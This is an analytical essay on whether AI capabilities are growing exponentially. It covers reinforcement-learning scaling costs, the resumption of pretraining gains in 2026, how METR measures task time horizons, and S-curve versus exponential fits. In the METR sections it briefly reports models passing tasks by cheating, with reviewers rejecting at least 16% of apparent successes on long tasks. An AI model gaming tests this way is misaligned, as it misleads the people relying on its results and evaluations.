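Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that reasoning models improved quickly because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, and that the easy gains are nearly over. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he wrote in November 2025 that most of the benefit comes from making a model think longer, which users pay for every time they run it.

Part of the evidence for this comes from comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write about 30 times as much before answering. On a mock AIME, Ord attributed 4 percentage points of the gain to RL at equal length and 45 to the extra length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 9 and 15, so the proportion depends a good deal on the test.

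On OpenAI's graphs for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL's slope is about half as steep, so it needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Ord therefore calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, times the RL compute. This figure is rounded. Taken literally, the o1 graph implies about 4,000 times, and a similar graph for o3, on which the score rose from 26% to 88%, implies about 7,000. Ten times as much RL improves the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

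Each row in the table below has ten times as much RL as the row above it, for roughly the same additional gain. That trade is excellent while RL is a tiny part of the training cost, but it becomes terrible once RL grows to a large part.

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
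| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much thinking to make up for a step of that size. Achieving the same gain through RL would take twice as many zeros, or 1,000,000 times as much RL. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

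*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from late 2025, relies on Ord's million-fold figure to argue that AGI is less than 0.1% likely by the end of 2032. It says that the gain from that much more computing would be modest and that users might not notice it. This misreads Ord, because the million-fold increase is what a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require, and users noticed that jump. The post also asks why no LLM had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field, but LLMs have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

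Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is a better reply. It accepts that the gains from RL come largely from longer thinking, but objects that the slopes were estimated from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one experiment, at much smaller scale, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one that DeepSeek had popularised. Doubling the slope of RL would shrink Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold, and his million-fold increase to 1,000-fold.

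The same reply argues that high running costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of any fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in running costs from longer thinking would be reversed in about a year and a half to two years. These savings come with a delay, so anyone who wants the newest abilities still pays the high price. The trend could also partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

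Ord expected most future gains from this kind of training to require many times more thinking. But in coding tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using a third as many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the cost per task stayed about the same because OpenAI had raised the price per token by a factor of 2.5. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the two models tied, and Astra's token savings did not make up for the higher price. OpenAI found a clearer gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

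None of this refutes the estimate of how RL scales, since nobody outside the companies knows how much RL went into Astra, and Ord allowed for another jump or two from RL that used little compute. The forecast was weaker than the estimate because it assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving longer thinking as the only way to turn more compute into better results.

### Andrew Ng's piecemeal argument

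Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of Google Brain, gives a different reason for scepticism in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He describes how laboratories add abilities once they have used up the open web. To teach a model a specialised area of medicine or finance, researchers find or generate data on it, remove what is poor or duplicated, and rewrite some of the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A person learns from far less text and practice, and can do a much wider range of things. Ng concludes that LLMs are not a path to AGI within a few years.

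Data on progress give this some support. When reasoning models arrived, three of the four measures Epoch AI examined began to rise faster. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* suggests, as one possible explanation, that recent RL had not focused on work under those conditions. If RL had made models more capable in general, that index should have risen faster too. The K2 Team trained five copies of a model, each for a different kind of work, and then merged them, which also looks a lot like the process Ng describes.

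Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view. He writes that the techniques modern AI uses for particular abilities are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, better pretraining would improve many abilities at once, without anyone having to build an environment for each. OpenAI's history supports both views. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while ability rose a great deal, which favours Ng's view. In 2026 the loss fell, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to OpenAI's post as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This seems to fit Pachocki's view better, although the model was also trained with RL, which works best in mathematics.

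Ng noted, as an example of their limits, that models couldn't use simple websites reliably. Astra's results on computer use suggest that this weakness is shrinking, but they don't count against Ng's argument, because Ng expected piecemeal work to "continue to drive rapid progress". The argument is about the kind of progress. A developer who adds skills one at a time can cover many jobs and still have a system that needs new training whenever a job changes. That would be a serious obstacle to AGI in Hassabis's sense, and a smaller one under OpenAI's economic definition, which requires only enough valuable work. Ng's account also gives a reason to doubt that progress will stay exponential, since people have to build all those environments unless AI systems take over that work.

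### Whether pretraining gains resumed

They did, and the clearest evidence is the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, which Mowshowitz dates to GPT-5.3. The loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by almost twice as much, to 0.76, between GPT-4 and a later model.

According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of this curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that doesn't explain a sharp fall that began in 2026. A quirk in OpenAI's test text also couldn't explain why the loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic falls too.

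Outside observers had already guessed something similar. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suspected that larger or better pretraining was behind both Mythos and a forthcoming OpenAI model codenamed Spud. Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations is less certain, since Anthropic has said that outsiders generally overestimate its training compute.

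It is harder to tell whether scale or new ideas brought the gains back. gw's catch-up explanation involves both. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw thinks OpenAI then scaled up quickly, using computing capacity built up in the meantime.

### What the slowdown did to the sceptical case

The general halt that Sparks forecast did not happen. The forecast was poor even in November 2024, because two months earlier OpenAI had released a preview of o1, with graphs showing a second way to use compute to raise scores. Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at its faster rate while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat.

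The narrower claim in 2024 that larger pretraining runs alone would not take OpenAI much further did much better, and was right for about two years. If "refining LLMs" means making pretraining runs bigger, the turn to reasoning models was a departure from it, and the episode supports the critics. Under a broader definition, which includes any improvement that keeps the LLM at the core, o1 was a refinement, since only the training after pretraining had changed. The broader definition seems more useful for forecasting, because a developer whose favourite method stalls will use whatever else works. But it also makes the optimists' claim easier to defend, because almost any successor that starts from an LLM will count in its favour.

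Sutskever became more specific in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. If Brockman's description of Spud is accurate, research did get pretraining improving again within months of the interview. But Sutskever had more fundamental research in mind. He expected existing methods to keep improving and still fall short, because models generalise so much worse than people do. A falling loss and shorter solutions don't settle whether he is right. Nor does the fact that a successor was ready the last time a method slowed down, since that happened only once, when RL was still such a small part of the cost of training that OpenAI could scale it up 10,000-fold.

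## METR's graph of task length

It is hard to tell from a pretraining loss or an exam score how much work a model could take over. The evaluation group METR tries to measure this more directly, by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. METR introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. Its graph of time horizons against model release dates is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the graph helped prompt calls for slower AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

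### How METR measures a time horizon

The version of the test that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. One eight-hour task is to make a Python program run faster by using a graphics chip. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that somebody who knew the code might need less time, and somebody who had never programmed such a chip would need more.

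METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group determines the time humans take on each task. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of two hours and eight hours average to four hours. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

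METR then runs each model six times on each task, with tools and the same instructions. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitted constant α reflects how good the model is overall, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(α − 1.39)/β</sup>.

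For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.56 and α about 4. With these values, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete 94% of five-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, METR's estimates are about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The 50% estimate is more than five times GPT-5's, while the 80% estimate is less than three times GPT-5's. Much of this difference may come from how the curve is fitted, rather than from models getting better at long tasks faster than they are getting reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises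 the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable modelling assumptions cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest corrections applied to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be about 8 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes, and the ratio between them would fall from about ten to a little over three.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a new model does better on long tasks but no better on short ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

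The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so a model can't get a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour problems. At its 50% horizon, a model's chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

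The professionals METR hires have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task in the test is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A colleague who already knows the project might need much less time.

METR gets the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. It estimates the horizons without using the dates, so the exponential growth is a finding. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but don't challenge that finding.

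### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth seemed to have sped up in 2024, but that estimate depended on only six models. The acceleration still looked modest in August 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the huge increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by that point, but GPT-5 fell well short.

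METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced the revised set of tasks, which had a third more tasks than the original and 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, still between six and seven months. Growth since 2024 was much faster, about tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. That post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of spending on compute, an argument close to Ord's about the cost of RL.

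The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The intervals for the two Opus models come from *How to game the METR plot* and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
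| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR changed the tasks and corrected its calculations over time. METR found that one correction, in March 2026, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

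The intervals widened because few of the tasks were still hard for the models. No task in the January set takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper parts of the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few tasks that the model still fails, one or two results can move the estimate by hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks, and when METR added Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

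METR published the longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found in this update that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on new tasks that need judgement.

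A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so the pace in November was about the same as in January. This measure did not yet show the slowdown that some people expected from the rising cost of RL.

### Errors in the human times

METR's graph depends on how long people take to complete each task, and those times are rough. METR treats them as exact, although a time may come from a handful of attempts or from an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

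These two results are consistent. If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the line on a logarithmic graph would shift without changing slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace, correcting the error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

It is unclear whether METR's recorded times are too short or too long. They may be too short because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who failed would probably have needed longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals who already know the project would need.

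An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, though nobody outside METR can test this. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

The November update has a similar problem, since most of its human times are estimates. An error in these could distort the recent trend much more than the long-term one. Suppose METR's estimators put week-long tasks at twice their real length but got the shorter ones right. This would add one false doubling. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon rose from about 12 hours to about 40, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. Without the false doubling, only 0.7 would remain, and the doubling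 time would be more than nine months. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the horizon doubled about nine times in three and a half years, so removing one doubling would only lengthen the average doubling time from about 4.5 months to 5.1.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, without assuming its shape. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

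This probably affects how to read past growth more than it affects the forecast. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o3's was about 90, so leading models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. During those years a small improvement would have produced a large rise in the horizon, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The horizon has kept multiplying since o3, and the flat stretch can't explain that growth, because every model from o3 onwards is above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to the one METR assumed.

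The exact shape of the curve matters less for the trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves of success against task length also give exponentially growing horizons. Forecasting the trend is a separate problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

METR has also found exponential growth on tests in other fields, though the length of task that models can complete differs between fields. A critic quoted by Transformer objects that these tests share many of the same sources of error. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. The agreement between the tests is still evidence of exponential growth, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent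 tests would give.

### Lewis's objection to the word "exponential"

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI ability is growing exponentially, because no measure of it has units of constant size. Better data on how long tasks take humans would not address this objection.

The argument starts from the point that a claim of exponential growth is a claim about ratios, which need a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. Zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Differences in Celsius can still be compared. One day can warm up twice as much as another, because an increase of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

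Most tests of ability have neither property. If one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not "50% better". The scores have a true zero and equal units only as counts of correct answers, not as measures of mathematical ability. Lewis thinks AI measures generally have the same limitation. They can usually rank models but can't show how far apart the models are.

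A time horizon is measured in hours, a perfectly good unit, but treating hours as a measure of ability raises the same difficulty again. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the two and a half months between the releases would have added more ability than the entire previous history of AI, which hardly anyone believes. If ability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the exponential becomes a straight line, much like the graph of Epoch AI's capability index, which rises roughly steadily. Lewis regards the two graphs as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and sees no way to tell which axis is right.

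A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every task is a chain of steps that each take a person ten minutes, and a model must get every step right.

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 11.5 hours |
| 99.5% | 5 | 23 hours |
| 99.75% | 2.5 | 46 hours |

The horizon doubles from row to row, while success on each step rises by half a percentage point and then by a quarter. The same three models would therefore show exponential growth on a plot of the last column and fading progress on a plot of the first. Real tasks are less tidy, since GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some and consistently fails at others, but the example shows that the horizon can grow exponentially without exponential growth in anything inside the model.

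Lewis also doubts that the faster rise since 2024 in both the time horizon and Epoch AI's index is good evidence of a real acceleration. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, so the tests change as the models do, and one artefact could produce the same bend in both graphs. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian later found is a plausible cause of such an artefact in METR's data, at least for 2024.

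Lewis's argument seems right about ability, and it counts against sceptics as much as optimists. "Diminishing returns" and "hitting a wall" are also statements about how much better one model is than another, so they require the same units, which we don't have. A sceptic who accepts the argument can deny that AI ability is growing exponentially, but can't then say it is slowing down.

### Forecasting in hours of work

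A forecaster can avoid much of Lewis's problem by predicting the horizon itself. Suppose a software company wants to know when an agent will be able to do a clearly specified job that would take an engineer a month. The answer depends on human working time, which has proper units, and the company needs no theory of what ability is.

A month of work is about 170 hours, which is 2.1 doublings from the horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. Models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or around the end of 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Uncertainty about human times widens this range by several months in each direction. The range is wide but narrow enough to plan with, provided that growth stays between the two rates.

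Cotra made this kind of forecast in January 2026, and it soon proved too cautious. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours, in case the faster recent growth was real, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by March Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. If METR's new estimates are right, GPT-6 Astra had reached about Cotra's 80th percentile by September. The trend continued, but Cotra gave too much weight to its slower early years.

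These forecasts cover the kind of task METR tests, and most jobs are messier. An employee has to work out what a vague request means, and no program checks the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

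Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's graph would suggest. A constant gap would matter little for predicting growth, for the same reason that a constant error in human times doesn't. The widening gap is probably the best evidence so far against applying METR's doubling time to ordinary work, but it is not yet strong evidence, because it covers four months at one company and Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or lack essential information, no model can reach 80%. Internal 50% horizons would be a fairer comparison.

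Extending the graph to AGI is harder still, because nobody knows what horizon AGI would need. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job with an eight-hour day. One forecaster might choose a month of work as the threshold and another a 40-year career, or about 80,000 hours. The difference is nearly nine doublings, which would take about two years and eight months at the recent pace and just over five years at the older pace.

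## Fitting exponentials and S-curves to the same data

Any forecast that extends METR's graph assumes that time horizons will keep growing exponentially. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data didn't support exponential growth even up to then. They fitted an S-curve to the data, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

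They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of it were. They repeated that aim in the version they wrote for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but gave it a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Where the S-curve gets its ceiling

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve is:

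h = γ / (1 + e<sup>−(δ<sub>1</sub>d + δ<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Here h is a model's horizon in minutes and d is its release date. The constant γ is the ceiling, and δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> set how steep the curve is and when it reaches its inflection point, which is exactly halfway to the ceiling.

METR had tried an S-curve too, on the data it had in March 2025, and reported an inflection far in the future. Two teams can fit the same shape to similar data and disagree this much because data from before the bend say very little about the ceiling. Suppose three models come out at equal intervals, and the first two have horizons of 50 and 100 minutes. The third then determines the whole curve:

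| Third model's horizon | Ceiling of the S-curve through all three |
|---|---|
| 160 minutes | 250 minutes |
| 180 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 190 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 200 minutes | none (the curve is an exponential) |

A 5% change in one measurement, from 190 to 200 minutes, removes the S-curve's ceiling. METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Its 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 on the original tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes. METR doesn't fit S-curves partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Having 15 models instead of three is only limited help, because the early ones look much the same under either curve and the ceiling depends on the last few.

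### What the error figures compare

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes, so the S-curve appears to fit the data much better.

The two curves were fitted to minimise different errors, though. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which means measuring errors in doublings. Suppose a curve puts a model with a 4-minute horizon at 8 minutes, and a model with a 160-minute horizon at 180. In minutes, the errors are 4 and 20, or 16 and 400 when squared, so the first hardly matters. In doublings, the errors are 1 and 0.17, so the first is much larger. METR's line fits the newest models less accurately in order to get the proportions right across all of them, so it scores worse when errors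 are measured in minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, so the S-curve could miss it by 100% and add very little to its total squared error.

The S-curve also has an advantage unrelated to AI. An exponential is the limiting case of an S-curve whose ceiling is infinitely high, so when both are fitted to the same target, the best S-curve can never have a larger error than the best exponential on the data used for fitting, even when the true process is exponential. Only testing predictions on AI models left out of the fit could show whether the bend is real, and Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR's figure of 0.98 for the share of variation its exponential explains has the same weakness, because it too describes only models METR had already measured.

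### How the ceiling compares with later models

The inflection date gives a rough value for the ceiling. According to METR, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks in April 2025, and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. The S-curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, and its ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes).

On 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. That was already above the ceiling, though it proved little on its own because the confidence interval included 200 minutes. But later in February METR added Opus 4.6, for which Lewis gives a corrected figure of 719 minutes.

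METR had switched to its revised tasks by then, and these tend to give higher horizons. Among recent models, GPT-5's horizon rose the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% brings it to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that, and GPT-6 Astra's, at about 40 hours, is nearly eight times as long. Some of the longest successes may not be genuine. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Cheating on that scale could inflate the recent horizons somewhat, but hardly eightfold.

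The simple S-curve therefore failed as a forecast within weeks. This rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but it isn't evidence for or against a ceiling of a few months.

### A base curve times a reasoning curve

The more interesting part of the paper is a second model, which tries to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. Ge and colleagues split a model's horizon into two parts:

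h = γ<sub>1</sub> × b × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × r)

The base capability b comes from pretraining and from any later training that doesn't teach reasoning. The reasoning capability r is zero for models not trained to reason. Both capabilities follow their own S-curves over time, and γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> set how much each contributes. The two parts multiply because reasoning helps a good base model a lot but a weak one very little. In the fitted model, the base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first preview of o1, and the reasoning curve reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

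This model's forecast stays close to METR's old seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, a seven-month doubling gives roughly six hours in June 2026. The reasoning curve is halfway up at that point, so if the base curve had nearly flattened, the whole model should level off at no more than about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level in February, and Astra's horizon in September was more than three times as long. The seven-month exponential, which has no ceiling, was also too low.

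The errors for this second model also depend heavily on the choice of target. The error is 204 with S-curves for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials for both. The second figure is more than eight times the error of METR's plain exponential, even though the plain exponential is a special case of the two-part one, with reasoning's contribution set to zero. If both were fitted and scored on the same target, the two-part exponential couldn't do worse. It does worse here because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the pass-or-fail results on individual tasks and then scored them in minutes. Comparing 204 with 2,875 is fairer because they fitted both models in the same way. That comparison favours S-curves, but again only on language models already in the data.

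### The theorem about staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when many technologies multiply together. In words, a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, keeps growing fast while one technology after another flattens, and levels off only after the last one does. In symbols, with k technologies whose inflections are α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

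Here x is time, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the standard S-curve, and α is at least 2. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for each phase:

- Up to time 0, f(x) equals e<sup>kx</sup> times a constant, to within a factor of five. This is ordinary exponential growth.
- Between time 0 and the last inflection, f(x) is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)<sup>2</sup>).
- After the last inflection, at x = kα, f(x) stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

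The authors describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base. The shrinking is easy to underrate. At any moment, the relative growth rate of f is roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their inflections, so it drops by about one each time a technology flattens. With three technologies and α = 2, the product grows like this:

| Time | Growth over the period |
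|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 202-fold |
| 2 to 4 | 49-fold |
| 4 to 6 | 8.2-fold |
| 6 to 8 | 2-fold |

The total still rises eightfold per period after two of the three technologies have passed their inflection points, so one technology stalling doesn't mean that progress is about to stop. However, the growth factor falls in every row, which would appear on METR's graph, with its logarithmic axis, as a line that keeps bending downwards. METR's line has instead bent upwards since 2019, from about 3.3-fold growth a year to about tenfold.

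The curve in the theorem bends the wrong way because all the technologies are present and growing from the start. The paper's verbal argument works better if new technologies arrive that contributed nothing before. Suppose that every two years somebody invents a method that multiplies horizons by ten over the next two years and then adds nothing more. Each method follows an S-curve, but horizons grow tenfold every two years until a new method fails to arrive, and then growth stops.

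The airspeed record followed roughly this pattern, according to Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over, and the record went through three or four such generations. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

On this view, someone who extends METR's line is betting that, in Ge and colleagues' words, "new breakthroughs will continue to prop up exponential progress". This point holds even though both fitted curves failed. Reasoning models took over as a source of progress in 2024, when larger pretraining runs were bringing little improvement, but nothing guarantees another breakthrough the next time gains shrink. Some optimists also expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the tenfold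 pace will soon fade, but still puts the median time to AGI at three years.

The two-part account fits 2026 less neatly. It has the base curve passing its inflection in November 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. One could say that an old technology started growing again or that a new one began inside it, depending on how finely one divides the technologies. Ge and colleagues accept that both of their parts could be divided further, into data, algorithms, network design and so on. But a forecaster who may add another S-curve whenever growth continues can explain any graph afterwards. Predicting a slowdown requires an estimate of how often large new methods arrive. Ge and colleagues leave that estimate to people who know the field, and two large sources of progress in seven years are too few to infer the rate from the graph.

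### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a test that avoids one of the main weaknesses of the Pennsylvania fit, because it scored each curve on models that weren't used to fit it. Epoch fitted a curve to the models released up to a given date, used it to predict the results of the next six months, and recorded the error. It then added the next model and repeated the process.

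Epoch AI did this with eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity on a particular date. It applied them to four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
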